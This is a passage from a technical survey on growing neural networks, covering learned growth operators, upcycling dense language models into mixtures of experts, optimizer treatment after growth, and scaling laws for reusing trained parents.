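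Neither result shows how often parent and child give the same answer. Training the maps also does nothing to preserve a habit that never comes up in the training batches, such as declining to answer questions about drug doses. But the maps apply to the whole network at once, so they can't easily remove one habit and keep everything else. A habit might therefore often survive this step by default, though this is an inference from the method's structure, since Wang and colleagues measured only loss and task performance.

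The parent's weights are also harder to recognise in a LiGO child than in a stacked one, because each row of a new matrix can mix many old rows. But if all layers share the maps, the child initially keeps a trace of the parent's smaller width. In the BERT example, each of the child's matrices uses at most 512 of its 768 dimensions, because multiplying the parent's matrices by A and B can't add dimensions. Continued training can then use the remaining ones.

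### Wider maps, smaller seeds and predicted layers

LiGO builds each type of weight matrix in the child only from the parent's matrices of the same type, so query matrices come only from query matrices. *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lets every parent weight contribute to every child weight. The full map between them would be huge, so the paper's operator, Mango, breaks it into four small maps, for matrix type, layer, input and output. In the simplest version, each coefficient of the full map is a product of four numbers, one from each small map. Growing DeiT-S to DeiT-B then takes about 590,000 numbers in total.

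Mango also trains its maps for 100 steps. Its formula, like LiGO's, minimises the loss on data, although Pan and colleagues describe the aim as preserving the parent's function. They found that more flexible maps made the child up to 1.19 percentage points more accurate at the start but did not speed up its continued training.

*Learngene* methods extract a small but important part of a large trained model and use it to initialise models of various sizes (*Learngene Search Across Multiple Datasets for Building Variable-Sized Models*, 2026). Earlier versions expanded this part by hand-designed rules, and only in depth. Xia and colleagues (2024) learn the expansion in both width and depth in *Initializing Variable-Sized Vision Transformers from Learngene with Learnable Transformation*. After one pass through ImageNet, their models did better than models trained from scratch for 100 passes.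 The one-pass figure leaves out the training of the large model, an even bigger omission here than in ordinary growth because the original model is larger than the models initialised from it.

In *CLIP-Map*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) run LiGO's construction in reverse to shrink CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found the maps hard to train from random starting values, because multiplying two random matrices can make the resulting weights far too large or too small. They instead start with diagonal maps, which copy part of the original model, and then train them.

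*LESA* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) learns from the parent's weights alone. It trains a small network to predict a layer's weights from those of the layers just below and above it, then uses that network to generate new layers between existing ones. The network works with compressed descriptions of the weight matrices, obtained by singular value decomposition. A 32-layer model provides only 30 training examples, one for each run of three consecutive layers, and training takes less than five minutes. An extra loss term keeps the predicted weights from shrinking to near zero.

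This doesn't preserve the parent's function, but it comes closer than SOLAR's rule. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, right after growth to 1.5 times the original number of layers:

| Parent | Before growth | LESA | SOLAR's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5.20 | 6.35 | 7.81 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.98 | 2.62 | 4.21 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.03 | 7.04 | 7.99 |
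| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 3.78 | 5.67 | too large to measure |

For the smaller Llama, the loss rose by 0.20 with LESA and by 0.41 with SOLAR's rule. After continued training on Wikipedia, the LESA version averaged 64.3 on a set of benchmarks, against 62.7 for *LLaMA Pro*'s method and 47.9 for SOLAR's. The comparison with SOLAR is unfair because Yang and colleagues froze the old layers in the LESA and *LLaMA Pro* versions but trained every layer of the SOLAR version. In their tests, LESA also trained more slowly and less steadily without freezing.

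The comparison with *LLaMA Pro* is also puzzling. Yang and colleagues report that LESA starts with the lowest loss of the three. But *LLaMA Pro*'s new blocks output zeros at first, so its model should start with exactly its parent's loss, and LESA's does not. Perhaps Yang and colleagues set up the *LLaMA Pro* baseline differently.

### Choosing new weights for their gradients

*GradMax* also uses data to set new weights, but it is designed for fast learning after growth and leaves the parent's function unchanged. It sets the new units' incoming weights to zero, so the outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. It then uses the outgoing weights that give the incoming weights the largest gradients.

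Suppose that a new unit receives an input of 1 and feeds two units in the next layer, and that the loss has gradients of 3 and 4 with respect to those two units' sums. The gradient of the incoming weight is 3 times the first outgoing weight plus 4 times the second (with the slope of the activation function taken as 1). Here are three choices of outgoing weights with the same overall size:

| Outgoing weights | Gradient of the incoming weight |
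|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 and −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 5 |

The last choice is the best possible because it points in the same direction as the gradients. With many inputs and examples, *GradMax* multiplies the next layer's gradients by the inputs and averages the resulting matrices over the data. It then uses the leading singular vectors of the average as the outgoing weights, one for each new unit.

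The paper tests this on small networks that learn to imitate another network. Growing the hidden layer from 25 units to 50 reached the same training loss as training at full size, with about 75% of the computation. When the layer grew from 5 units to 10, every growth method did worse than training from scratch, although *GradMax* came closer than adding random units. Its advantage over random units lasted for at least 500 steps.

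Wang and colleagues count *GradMax* among methods that are hard to apply to modern transformers, because such methods may add one unit at a time or need computationally heavy searches. But *GradMax* can add several units at once, and in the small networks its calculation took less time than a single training step. These experiments did not test whether it is useful for large language models.

### Do learned maps beat simple rules?

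Pan and colleagues reran LiGO and *bert2BERT*, whose rule is fixed, alongside Mango. The DeiT models are the same as in LiGO's own experiments, so the first two columns can be compared directly:

| Method | DeiT, Wang and colleagues | DeiT, Pan and colleagues | BERT, Pan and colleagues | GPT, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bert2BERT* | 40.8% | 64.4% | 35.6% | 43.2% |
| LiGO | 55.4% | 55.7% | 33.5% | 38.1% |
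| Mango | not tested | 76.4% | 39.2% | 59.9% |

The two teams report almost the same result for LiGO, but their results for *bert2BERT* differ by 24 points, and it did worse still in *LEMON*'s image tests. A fixed rule's result evidently depends heavily on who sets it up. Mango's lead also needs independent confirmation, since each team's own method came first in its own tests.

In the largest independent test, reported in *Stacking Your Transformers*, learned maps did no better than plain stacking at adding depth and worse than copying at adding width. The test used its own version of LiGO, so a better version might do somewhat better. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* reports better results than Net2Net from an even simpler rule, which shrinks the old weights, pads them with zeros and adds noise, but the paper's main experiments don't include LiGO.

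Learned maps such as LiGO and Mango have probably performed weakly in part because they minimise the child's loss at the start of training rather than its loss later on. In Pan and colleagues' GPT experiment, LiGO started with a lower loss than *bert2BERT* but then learned more slowly. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* cites a 2024 result by Karp and colleagues that the loss after a short period of training predicts the ranking of growth operators better than the loss at the start. A learned map could minimise that later loss instead, but each step of learning the map would then require several steps of training the child.

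## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Most of the growth operators described so far produce a larger dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, so the child needs more computation per token than its parent. Upcycling avoids much of this extra computation by turning a dense model into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

### Experts and a router

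In a mixture of experts, several feed-forward networks, called experts, take the place of a layer's single feed-forward block. A small extra matrix, the router, gives each expert a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the token passes only through the few experts with the highest ones. The layer's output is

y = sum of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the selected experts

where Eᵢ is expert i and pᵢ its probability. For example, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, describe a model with 64 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. The model has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for any one token, though the hardware still has to hold them all in memory.

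Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the standard recipe for making such a model from a dense one:

1. Copy the embedding table, attention blocks, normalisation and output layer unchanged.
2. Replace some of the feed-forward blocks (usually half, in their experiments) with sets of experts, each an exact copy of the block it replaces.
3. Give each set a router with random weights.
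4. Continue training the whole network.

Many later projects convert every layer. In the models trained for *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025), using eight experts and selecting two for each token multiplies the number of stored parameters by about 6.25 but the number used per token by only 1.75, excluding embeddings.

### When the child matches its parent

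At first, all the experts in a layer are the same network F. Whichever ones the router selects, the output is therefore

y = (sum of the selected pᵢ) × F(x)

and the child computes its parent's function exactly if the selected probabilities sum to one. Suppose that four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the top two sum to 0.83, so where the parent's block outputs 26, the child's outputs 21.7. Applying softmax to the two selected scores alone gives 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to one, and the output is 26 again.

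The loss of scale is usually worse than in this example, because a new router's scores are all close to zero. With eight experts, each gets a probability of about 1/8, so the top two together produce about a quarter of the parent's output. Upcycling preserves the parent's function only if the selected experts' probabilities sum to one, although Liew and colleagues write that it does so regardless of the routing.

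In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) consistently got better results by applying softmax to the router's scores before selecting experts rather than after. They suggest that the absolute size of the router's output carries useful information, which is lost when selection comes first. Selecting first also fails if each token uses only one expert, because the softmax of a single score is always 1 and the router gets no gradient.

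They make up for the lost scale by enlarging the experts' weights. With two of eight experts selected, the output has to grow by a factor of 4. Their 15-billion-parameter model squares the output of ReLU, so multiplying both feed-forward matrices by c multiplies the block's output by c³. The required c is therefore the cube root of 4, about 1.59. This correction is approximate because the router's probabilities aren't perfectly equal. It is less accurate with SwiGLU, the activation function in many recent models, because doubling SwiGLU's input doesn't scale its output by a fixed factor. The scaling still improved the loss by 1.5%.

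The original recipe couldn't have reproduced the dense model exactly in any case. Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly let each expert choose its tokens, so a token might be chosen by several experts or by none, and the block adds nothing to a token that no expert chooses. Quality dropped at first, and the drop was larger with more experts or more converted layers. Making each token's router weights sum to one helped their image models but hurt their language models.

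### Splitting the block into smaller experts

Many recent models use more, smaller experts because this allows more combinations. There are 28 ways to choose two experts out of eight, but 1,820 ways to choose four out of 16. To upcycle a model into small experts, an engineer splits the hidden units of the feed-forward block into groups, or shards, and copies each shard several times.

Splitting is exact by itself, because a feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its hidden units. In the earlier example, two hidden units had values of 2 and 3 and outgoing weights of 4 and 6, so they contributed 8 and 18. Let A be an expert made from the first unit and B one made from the second, and add a copy of each, A′ and B′. The router then selects two of the four:

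| Selected experts | Sum of their outputs |
|---|---|
| One copy of each shard | 8 + 18 = 26 |
| A and A′ | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| B and B′ | 18 + 18 = 36 |

Only the first row matches the parent. When He and colleagues split a model without controlling which shards the router selected or correcting the scale, the loss was very high and never fell back to the parent's.

Their solution, virtual group initialisation, gives A and B the same random router weights, and A′ and B′ another shared set. The router then scores A and B equally for every token, so the top two are always either A and B or A′ and B′. The output still needs rescaling, because with G shards, E copies of each and T experts selected, it shrinks to about T/(E × G²) of the parent's. For eight shards, eight copies and eight selected experts, that is 1/64, and multiplying each of the three matrices in an expert by 4 restores the output,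 because 4³ = 64. Nvidia's training library now supports both virtual groups and weight scaling, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

### How identical experts come to differ

Copied experts start to diverge at the first training step because the router sends them different tokens, which give them different gradients, whereas equal copies of a unit in a dense layer stay identical.

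If the experts start out identical and the router's probabilities for the selected experts sum to one, the output is the same whichever experts the router selects, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient until the experts differ. Engineers usually add a second loss term that penalises uneven use of the experts. He and colleagues found that without this term, some experts went unused and training stalled early.

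How far the experts move depends heavily on the learning rate. He and colleagues upcycled a model with 2 billion parameters and compared each expert's weights with the original block's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction. At the low learning rate with which the parent had finished training, the similarity stayed close to 1. When they raised the rate to the parent's peak, it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model ended with a lower loss. The better child was therefore the one whose weights resembled the parent's less. (Similarity of weights is also the main evidence in a dispute over whether Huawei derived its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen.)

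They add that the high rate caused no catastrophic forgetting. But they trained and tested this model on the kind of data its parent was trained on, so they wouldn't have noticed if it had lost a behavior that such data rarely requires.

### Giving up part of the parent

*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) makes the experts differ from the start. For each expert, it picks half of the hidden units at random and replaces all the weights into and out of those units with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals. If a token uses two experts, any given hidden unit of the parent survives in both with probability 1/4, in one with probability 1/2, and in neither with probability 1/4. The child therefore does not start out computing the same function as its parent. Across all eight experts, however, about 99.6% of the parent's hidden units survive in at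 least one.

They compared several ways of turning a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters into a mixture of eight experts. The parent had trained on 1 trillion tokens, and each mixture then trained on 500 billion:

| Starting weights | Average score on 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Parent, before upcycling | 32.5 |
| All weights random | 34.5 |
| Experts copied | 37.4 |
| Experts from versions of the parent specialised in Japanese, English and code | 38.6 |
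| Experts random, everything else copied | 38.9 |
| Experts copied, with noise | 39.1 |
| Half of each expert's hidden units random | 40.3 |

The specialised versions took another 300 billion tokens to train. The model with random experts inherited none of the parent model's feed-forward weights, yet it did better than the model that inherited all of them. A good score after upcycling is therefore poor evidence that the new model has kept what the parent stored in its feed-forward blocks.

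Plain copying may do worse because its experts fail to specialise. In the copied model, the router came to rely on just two experts in each layer. But forcing it to use the experts in every layer more evenly hardly changed the loss, so unused experts can't be the whole explanation.

The method also worked with a parent of 3.7 billion parameters. The child scored 44.4, about the same as a dense model with 13 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues say it took a quarter of the dense model's computation, but the figure is 63% if the parent's training is included. Comparing the child with its parent is more telling. The parent reached only 41.1 after they trained it on about 2.1 trillion tokens, which took more computation than training the original parent and its child together.

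It is unclear whether adding simpler noise to copied experts helps. Komatsuzaki and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues both tried it and saw no benefit. *SPRI* (2026) argues that unstructured changes can damage what the parent learned, especially when little further training is possible, so it derives the differences between experts from the parent's weight matrices. *Router Upcycling* (2025) focuses instead on the router, which it builds from the parent's attention weights.

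*MASKerade* (2026) preserves more of the parent than any of these methods. It freezes the parent's feed-forward weights and learns a set of on-off masks over them, so each expert is a different selection of the parent's connections. The child can still behave differently from the parent, because switching off a connection changes what the block computes.

### Upcycling against training from scratch

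In 2022, Komatsuzaki and colleagues reported the first results, from upcycling T5 language models and vision transformers. They compared the upcycled models with the same dense parents trained further without growth. Raising one vision model's accuracy by a percentage point took 58% of the parent's original training time with continued dense training, and 13% with upcycling. Upcycling a language model also worked better than deepening it by repeating layers. A mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120% of the parent's training computation to catch up with the upcycled language model.

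Ethan He and colleagues later confirmed the advantage over continued dense training at a larger scale. They trained Nemotron-4, a dense model with 15 billion parameters, on another trillion tokens, and trained an upcycled version on the same data. The upcycled version scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 65.3% for the dense model.

The advantage over training from scratch has held up less well. Muennighoff and colleagues upcycled a model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts with two active. An equivalent model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the parent's total, and was pulling ahead by 600 billion. They note that the 2022 experiments used a different kind of transformer and let experts choose tokens. They also suspect that their parent model had trained for so long that its weights were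 already very good for a dense model, which left little room to explore.

Upcycling also ties the child to decisions made for the parent. This parent lacked an extra normalisation of queries and keys that makes training more stable, and its initial random weights came from a distribution that makes training less stable. An engineer could add the normalisation later but couldn't change the initial weights. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to avoid both problems and planned to train on 5 trillion tokens, so they trained OLMoE from scratch.

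Liew and colleagues tried to predict when each approach wins. For a given architecture and model size, they fit the child's loss L with

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens the parent trained on, D₂ the number the child trained on, and the other symbols are positive constants. A longer-trained parent gives the child a lower loss at the start, through the first power. But it also shrinks the second exponent, so the child improves more slowly.

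In the version fitted across model sizes, training the parent on more data slows later improvement only slightly. Ten times as much continued training removes 14.6% of the data-dependent part of the loss if the parent trained on 1 billion tokens, and 13.9% if it trained on 100 billion. Ten times as much training from scratch removes 31%, so a model trained from scratch eventually catches up.

When parent and child train on equal amounts of data, upcycling a 1-billion-parameter parent beats training from scratch only up to about 4 billion tokens each. Beyond that, a model trained from scratch on the child's share of the data does better, even though the comparison leaves out the parent's training. If no parent exists yet, the fit implies that training one in order to upcycle it is never the best use of a fixed budget. The fit is based on experiments with at most a few hundred billion tokens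 and 7 billion total parameters, so the exact thresholds may not hold for larger models. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found the same pattern when growing dense models.

### Upcycling in 2026

Companies still upcycle models for long training runs. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba turned a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters into mixtures with 8 billion and 17.3 billion, then trained them on about 5 trillion tokens. For the smaller mixture, they split each feed-forward block into eight shards, made 232 experts from them, and re-initialised part of each expert as in *Drop-Upcycling*. In a test on 100 billion tokens, the larger design learned much faster when upcycled than when started from random weights.

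Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DivMoE*, got a very different result from the same combination of small experts and partial re-initialisation. They upcycled a model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each version on 500 billion tokens:

| Method | Average on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| From scratch, small experts | 22.2% |
| *Drop-Upcycling*, small experts | 23.2% |
| *Drop-Upcycling*, full-size experts | 50.2% |
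| Virtual groups, small experts | 51.1% |
| *DivMoE* | 55.6% |

*DivMoE* builds its experts from four versions of the parent, specialised in different subjects, and requires each token to use experts from different subjects. Lou and colleagues attribute the low score in the second row to a router that keeps selecting the same few experts.

Missing shards don't explain why Alibaba succeeded with this combination. A router choosing experts at random would pick one copy of each shard 57% of the time in the *DivMoE* set-up, but only 0.3% of the time in Alibaba's smaller model. The low scores also look odd. The model in the second row got 14.5% on multiple-choice science questions and 32.5% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 25% and 50%. Perhaps it often failed to answer in the expected format, in which case the table understates how much it had learned.

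Engineers can also add experts to a model that is already a mixture. *Beyond Sunk Costs* does this with trained mixtures, and *EMO* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) doubles the number of experts four times during training, from 8 to 128. Each token uses eight experts throughout, so the model is effectively dense in the first stage. More experts add little arithmetic, but they slow training because the processors have to store and exchange more data.

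The new experts start with random weights, while the old ones keep theirs. The loss jumped at each expansion and recovered within about 10,000 steps. After 1.92 trillion tokens, the grown model had a loss of 1.017, against 0.994 for a model with 128 experts from the start. The grown model used 10% fewer processor hours, a modest reduction for a noticeably worse loss. A full-size model trained for 10% less time might have done just as well.

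## Training after growth and how long the head start lasts

The growth operator sets only the child's starting weights. Before training resumes, an engineer also has to choose a learning rate, decide what to do with the optimizer's records of earlier training, and make sure the new units will learn something the old ones haven't. Poor choices can waste much of the head start almost immediately. Even with good choices, a network trained from scratch often catches up in a long run, though it takes longer to do so.

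### Growing the optimizer along with the network

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Each step changes the weight by roughly

learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a short warm-up and falls later in training. Shen and colleagues argue in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* that a growth operator should produce the whole training state, which consists of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the learning rate schedule.

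"Staged Training for Transformer Language Models" sets two conditions for growing a network. The larger network should start with the smaller one's loss, which a function-preserving operator guarantees. It should then learn as fast as a network of its own size trained from scratch to the same loss. The paper calls this second condition preserving the training dynamics, and tests it by experiment because algebra can't guarantee it.

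"Staged Training for Transformer Language Models" grows Adam's averages along with the weights, so that the grown network's loss falls as fast as that of a full-size network trained from scratch. If growth halves a weight's gradient, for example, the method halves its average gradient and quarters its average squared gradient. The method also changes the grown network's position in the learning-rate schedule. Suppose the small network reached a loss of 3.2 after 10,000 steps, and a full-size network trained from scratch would reach it after 6,000. The grown network then continues from step 6,000 of the full-size network's schedule. The paper found that this ratio, 0.6 in the example, depends on the growth operator but not on the size of the model, so an engineer can measure it on small models with little compute.

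Setting the averages to zero or restarting the schedule made training unstable, even though the child started with exactly its parent's loss.

Timing matters too. A small network learns quickly for its cost at first and then slows down. Shen and colleagues grow it when the slope of its loss curve falls to a set threshold. Growing earlier gives up some cheap learning, and growing later spends computation on a network that has nearly stopped improving. The table shows how much computation they saved on a GPT-2 model with 768 million parameters, including the parent's training:

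| Length of the run from scratch | Loss to match | Saving, depth doubled once | Saving, depth doubled twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 3.21 | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| 10,000 steps | 3.03 | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| 14,000 steps | 2.97 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The saving shrinks quickly as the target gets harder. Even the longest of these runs used about 10 tokens per parameter, very few by current standards.

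Their width operator puts two copies of the parent side by side and grows Adam's averages in the same way for both, so the two halves should receive identical updates and stay identical. They don't discuss this weakness, but they report that the wider child learned as fast as a full-size network. If so, something must have made the halves differ, perhaps dropout.

### Making the new units useful

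Yu and colleagues designed SPARKLING to widen a network halfway through training, when the smaller network has already learned a lot. It keeps the copied weights and uses the optimizer to make the copies diverge.

SPARKLING first controls the size of the values passing through the network. A unit adds up many products of inputs and weights. If the number of inputs doubles and the new products are unrelated to the old ones, the root mean square of the sum grows by a factor of √2, so SPARKLING multiplies the weights by 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the new inputs and weights are both copies, the sum doubles and the factor is 1/2. This is Net2Net's rule for doubling a layer, so the child still computes its parent's function.

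After growth, one method keeps Adam's running averages for the original units but starts those of the new units at zero. Suppose the gradient of a weight has recently averaged 2, and the next batch gives −1 for both the original weight and its copy. With a typical decay rate of 0.9, the original's average becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, and the copy's becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The two weights therefore move in opposite directions, although their gradients are the same. Copying the averages to the new units, or clearing all of them, would keep the copies identical, and both alternatives did worse in the experiments.

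SPARKLING briefly raises the learning rate for the new units only. The rate climbs to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps, then falls again with the rest of the schedule.

The separate treatment accounts for most of the benefit. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts experiment, copying alone gave a final loss of 2.3318. Adding rescaling lowered it to 2.3276, adding separate treatment lowered it to 2.3166, and adding both lowered it to 2.3153. With other ways of filling the new weights, rescaling changed the loss by less than 0.001.

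The table compares the full method with training from scratch on the same 200 billion tokens. The grown models were widened after 100 billion:

| What doubles | Computation saved | Loss, grown | Loss, from scratch | Average of 12 tasks, grown | Average of 12 tasks, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of each expert | 20% | 2.3153 | 2.3096 | 60.30 | 59.64 |
| Main vector | 25% | 2.2933 | 2.2795 | 61.13 | 60.46 |
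| Both | 35% | 2.2415 | 2.2225 | 62.55 | 60.89 |

The savings come from using fewer parameters early in training. In the last row, the model uses 450 million parameters per token for the first half of training and 1.5 billion for the second, an average of 975 million, or 65% of the full size. With this reduced computation, the grown models had a slightly higher loss. When Yu and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total computation, the grown ones had a lower loss, by about 0.016 in the first case.

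More than half of each grown model's lead on the tasks comes from the arithmetic test. In the last row, the grown model scored 66.0 on that test and the model trained from scratch scored 55.0. Yu and colleagues suggest that growth leads to weights that generalise better, but they also trained the grown models with a higher learning rate, which could explain some of the difference.

They tried Shen and colleagues' treatment of the optimizer and schedule in the same setting, and it ended at 2.3426, worse than plain copies. Preserving the parent's pace of learning evidently isn't enough when the copies can't diverge. However, they used their own version of this competing method and applied it much later in training than it was designed for.

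Engineers haven't settled on one way to resume training after growth. *KITE* (2026), which copies a language model's layers into two stacks, keeps Adam's records for one stack and the shared parts, and starts new ones for the other stack. It continues the parent's learning-rate schedule without a separate warm-up for the new stack. *Growing to See* (2026), on vision transformers, also keeps the old parameters' records and doesn't repeat the warm-up. Both treat the old parameters as Shen and Yu do, but neither uses SPARKLING's temporary learning-rate increase for the new ones.

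### Shrinking what the parent supplies

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* goes further and deliberately weakens the parent's contribution. Its rule, shrink-zero-perturb, pads each of the parent's weight matrices with zeros, multiplies the result by 0.4, and adds random noise to every entry:

child's weights = 0.4 × padded parent's weights + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1/√width, or about 0.03 for a width of 1,024. At that width, a weight of 0.10 in the parent becomes 0.04 plus or minus about 0.03 in the child. The same rule applies to every part of the network, including heads and normalisation, and the child no longer computes the same function as its parent.

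The rule adapts a remedy for loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. Researchers have linked this decline to units that no longer respond to any input, weights that have grown large, and matrices that use few of their available dimensions. Shrinking the inherited weights gives the new units more relative influence. The noise is needed because a new unit with zeros on both sides gets no gradient. In one test, a child without noise ended with a loss of 2.76, one with very little noise reached 2.50, and one with the standard amount reached 2.46. Multipliers between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best.

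The experiments trained GPT-2-style models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters and grew them only in width. Shrink-zero-perturb learned faster than Net2Net and training from scratch. It also beat HyperCloning, but the lead shrank during training. When a model grew from 77 million to 287 million parameters, the loss very early in training was 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 with HyperCloning. Near the end, the losses were 1.67 and 1.69.

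In one pair from the HyperCloning results, doubling the width of a model with 32 million parameters should have produced a child that started with exactly its parent's loss, about 2.2 according to the paper's fitted formula. But after 0.2% of the run, the child's loss was 3.78. Either the set-up kept the growth from being exact, or the first updates destroyed much of what the child had inherited. The learning rate came from tuning networks trained from scratch, and a function-preserving child may need a lower one, as the first Net2Net children did.

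The choice of learning rate also interacts with width. The paper transfers it with a rule called μP, under which the rate for most weight matrices halves when the width doubles. In small test networks, this worked almost as well as a full search at the new width. Keeping the parent's settings unchanged worked worse as the growth factor increased, although Net2Net tolerated it better than shrink-zero-perturb did. (This is one practical advantage of preserving the function.)

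At 1.2 billion parameters, the grown model beat the one trained from scratch on all six multiple-choice tests, but several scores were close to guessing. On MMLU, the grown model scored 26.4% and the other 26.0%, where guessing gives 25%. The comparison used one model of each kind, and the paper presents the result only as a sanity check.

### How large a step to take

The same paper estimates the largest growth factor at which growing a given parent still beats training from scratch. It does this by fitting a curve to the losses of children with the same final size but different parents. The table shows this limit at several points in the training of a 287-million-parameter child. A limit of 1 means that growth no longer helps.

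| Share of the run completed | Shrink-zero-perturb, parent free | Shrink-zero-perturb, parent's training counted | Net2Net, parent free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12.4 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 52% | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 88% | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods appeared to work well at the halfway point, but by the end Net2Net had no advantage left, and shrink-zero-perturb had one only for someone who already had the trained parent. The exact limits are uncertain. When the researchers refitted the curve to random resamples of the data, the last figure in the first column averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

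The paper recommends a growth factor of 2 as the safest choice, at the low end of the range of 2 to 4 that Du and colleagues found best for stacking. With a larger factor, the parent supplies a smaller share of the child. The paper tracked several properties of the weights during training, such as their size and the number of dimensions in use, and found that these looked more like those of a network trained from scratch as the growth factor rose. This suggests that a larger factor dilutes the parent's influence. But two networks can have similar weight statistics and still contain different features, so the finding doesn't show that everything specific to the parent is gone.

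The gains also depend on how long the child trains. They were clearest at up to 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and shrank beyond that with no sharp threshold. The fitted constants imply that a child with 77 million parameters loses its lead at a few dozen tokens per parameter, while one with 1.2 billion never loses it.

The second prediction is probably an artefact of extrapolating the fit too far. Many released models, including the OLMo parent used for HyperCloning, train for far longer than any of these.

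### The saturation law

The trade-off seen in upcycling, where a longer-trained parent gives the child a better start but slower learning, also appears in dense models. Liew and Kato measured it in more than 450 training runs and fitted the same formula:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × log D₁) + E

As before, L is the child's loss, and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens that the parent and the child trained on. A sets the overall scale, and E is the loss that remains however much data either model trains on. α₁ measures how much the parent's training helps, and α₂ measures how quickly continued training would lower the loss if the parent's training didn't interfere. α₃ measures that interference. The logarithm is natural. Leaving out α₃ nearly tripled the formula's error for stacked models.

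For stacking that doubles the number of layers, the fitted constants are A = 33.394, α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003. With a parent trained on 10 billion tokens, the exponent on D₂ is −0.119 + 0.003 × 23.03 = −0.050. With 100 billion it is −0.043. The table gives the part of the loss that depends on data, which is everything except E and a term for model size:

| Child's training tokens | Parent trained on 10 billion | Parent trained on 100 billion | Difference |
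|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.427 | 1.369 | 0.058 |
| 100 billion | 1.272 | 1.240 | 0.032 |
| 1 trillion | 1.134 | 1.123 | 0.011 |

As the child's training grows from 10 billion tokens to 1 trillion, the better-trained parent always gives the better child, but its advantage shrinks by four fifths. The formula implies that the curves for any two parents cross where log D₂ = α₁/α₃ = 29, at about 4 trillion tokens. This figure is very sensitive to rounding in α₃, which is published to only one significant digit. Values from 0.0025 to 0.0035 all round to 0.003, and they put the crossing anywhere from more than a quadrillion tokens down to about 60 billion.

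Liew and Kato looked for a point where the child of a longer-trained parent falls behind the child of a less-trained one, and didn't clearly find it. They stacked parents with 0.5 billion parameters into children with 1 billion. After 148 billion tokens of continued training, the child of a parent trained on 74 billion tokens had a loss 0.008 lower than the child of one trained on 9 billion. After 258 billion, the gap was 0.004, with an error of 0.001 to 0.002 on each loss. By then, training the parent on eight times as many tokens made almost no difference to the child's loss.

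The grown models compare less well with training from scratch. After those 258 billion tokens, the best grown model had a loss of 2.16, while Liew and Kato's fitted law for training from scratch gives about 2.10 for the same size and amount of data. They also estimate that stacking could benefit a model with 100 billion parameters for up to about 13 trillion tokens in each phase, and smaller models for even longer. This estimate looks unreliable because it is hard to reconcile with the result at 1 billion parameters.

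The cause of the slowdown is still unclear. Long-trained parents produced children with larger gradients, which may mean that their weights sit in a steep region where further progress is difficult. But Liew and Kato found no clear link with the size of the weights, one of the usual signs of lost plasticity and one that shrink-zero-perturb acts on directly. (OpenAI Five, a game-playing agent that its engineers enlarged several times, also reached a plateau late in training.)

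### A stable start or room to move

The symmetry between identical copies may have done more harm in these results than preserving the parent's function exactly. Most of the exact methods that did worse, including Net2Net and HyperCloning, also relied on identical copies. SPARKLING's best version starts from an exact copy too, but it did better than the inexact alternatives in the same experiments once the optimizer treated the copies differently.

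*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* supports this reading on a very small scale. It doubled the width of an 8.5-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and compared exact copies with a child that holds the parent in one half and starts with the other half inactive. The copies did best in every 16-step test. Over 128 steps, they did better than the other child when training used dropout and shuffled data, but worse when it used neither. Dropout can make identical copies diverge, so the mathematics predicts this pattern. The study used only one or two random seeds, and 128 steps is a tiny fraction of normal training.

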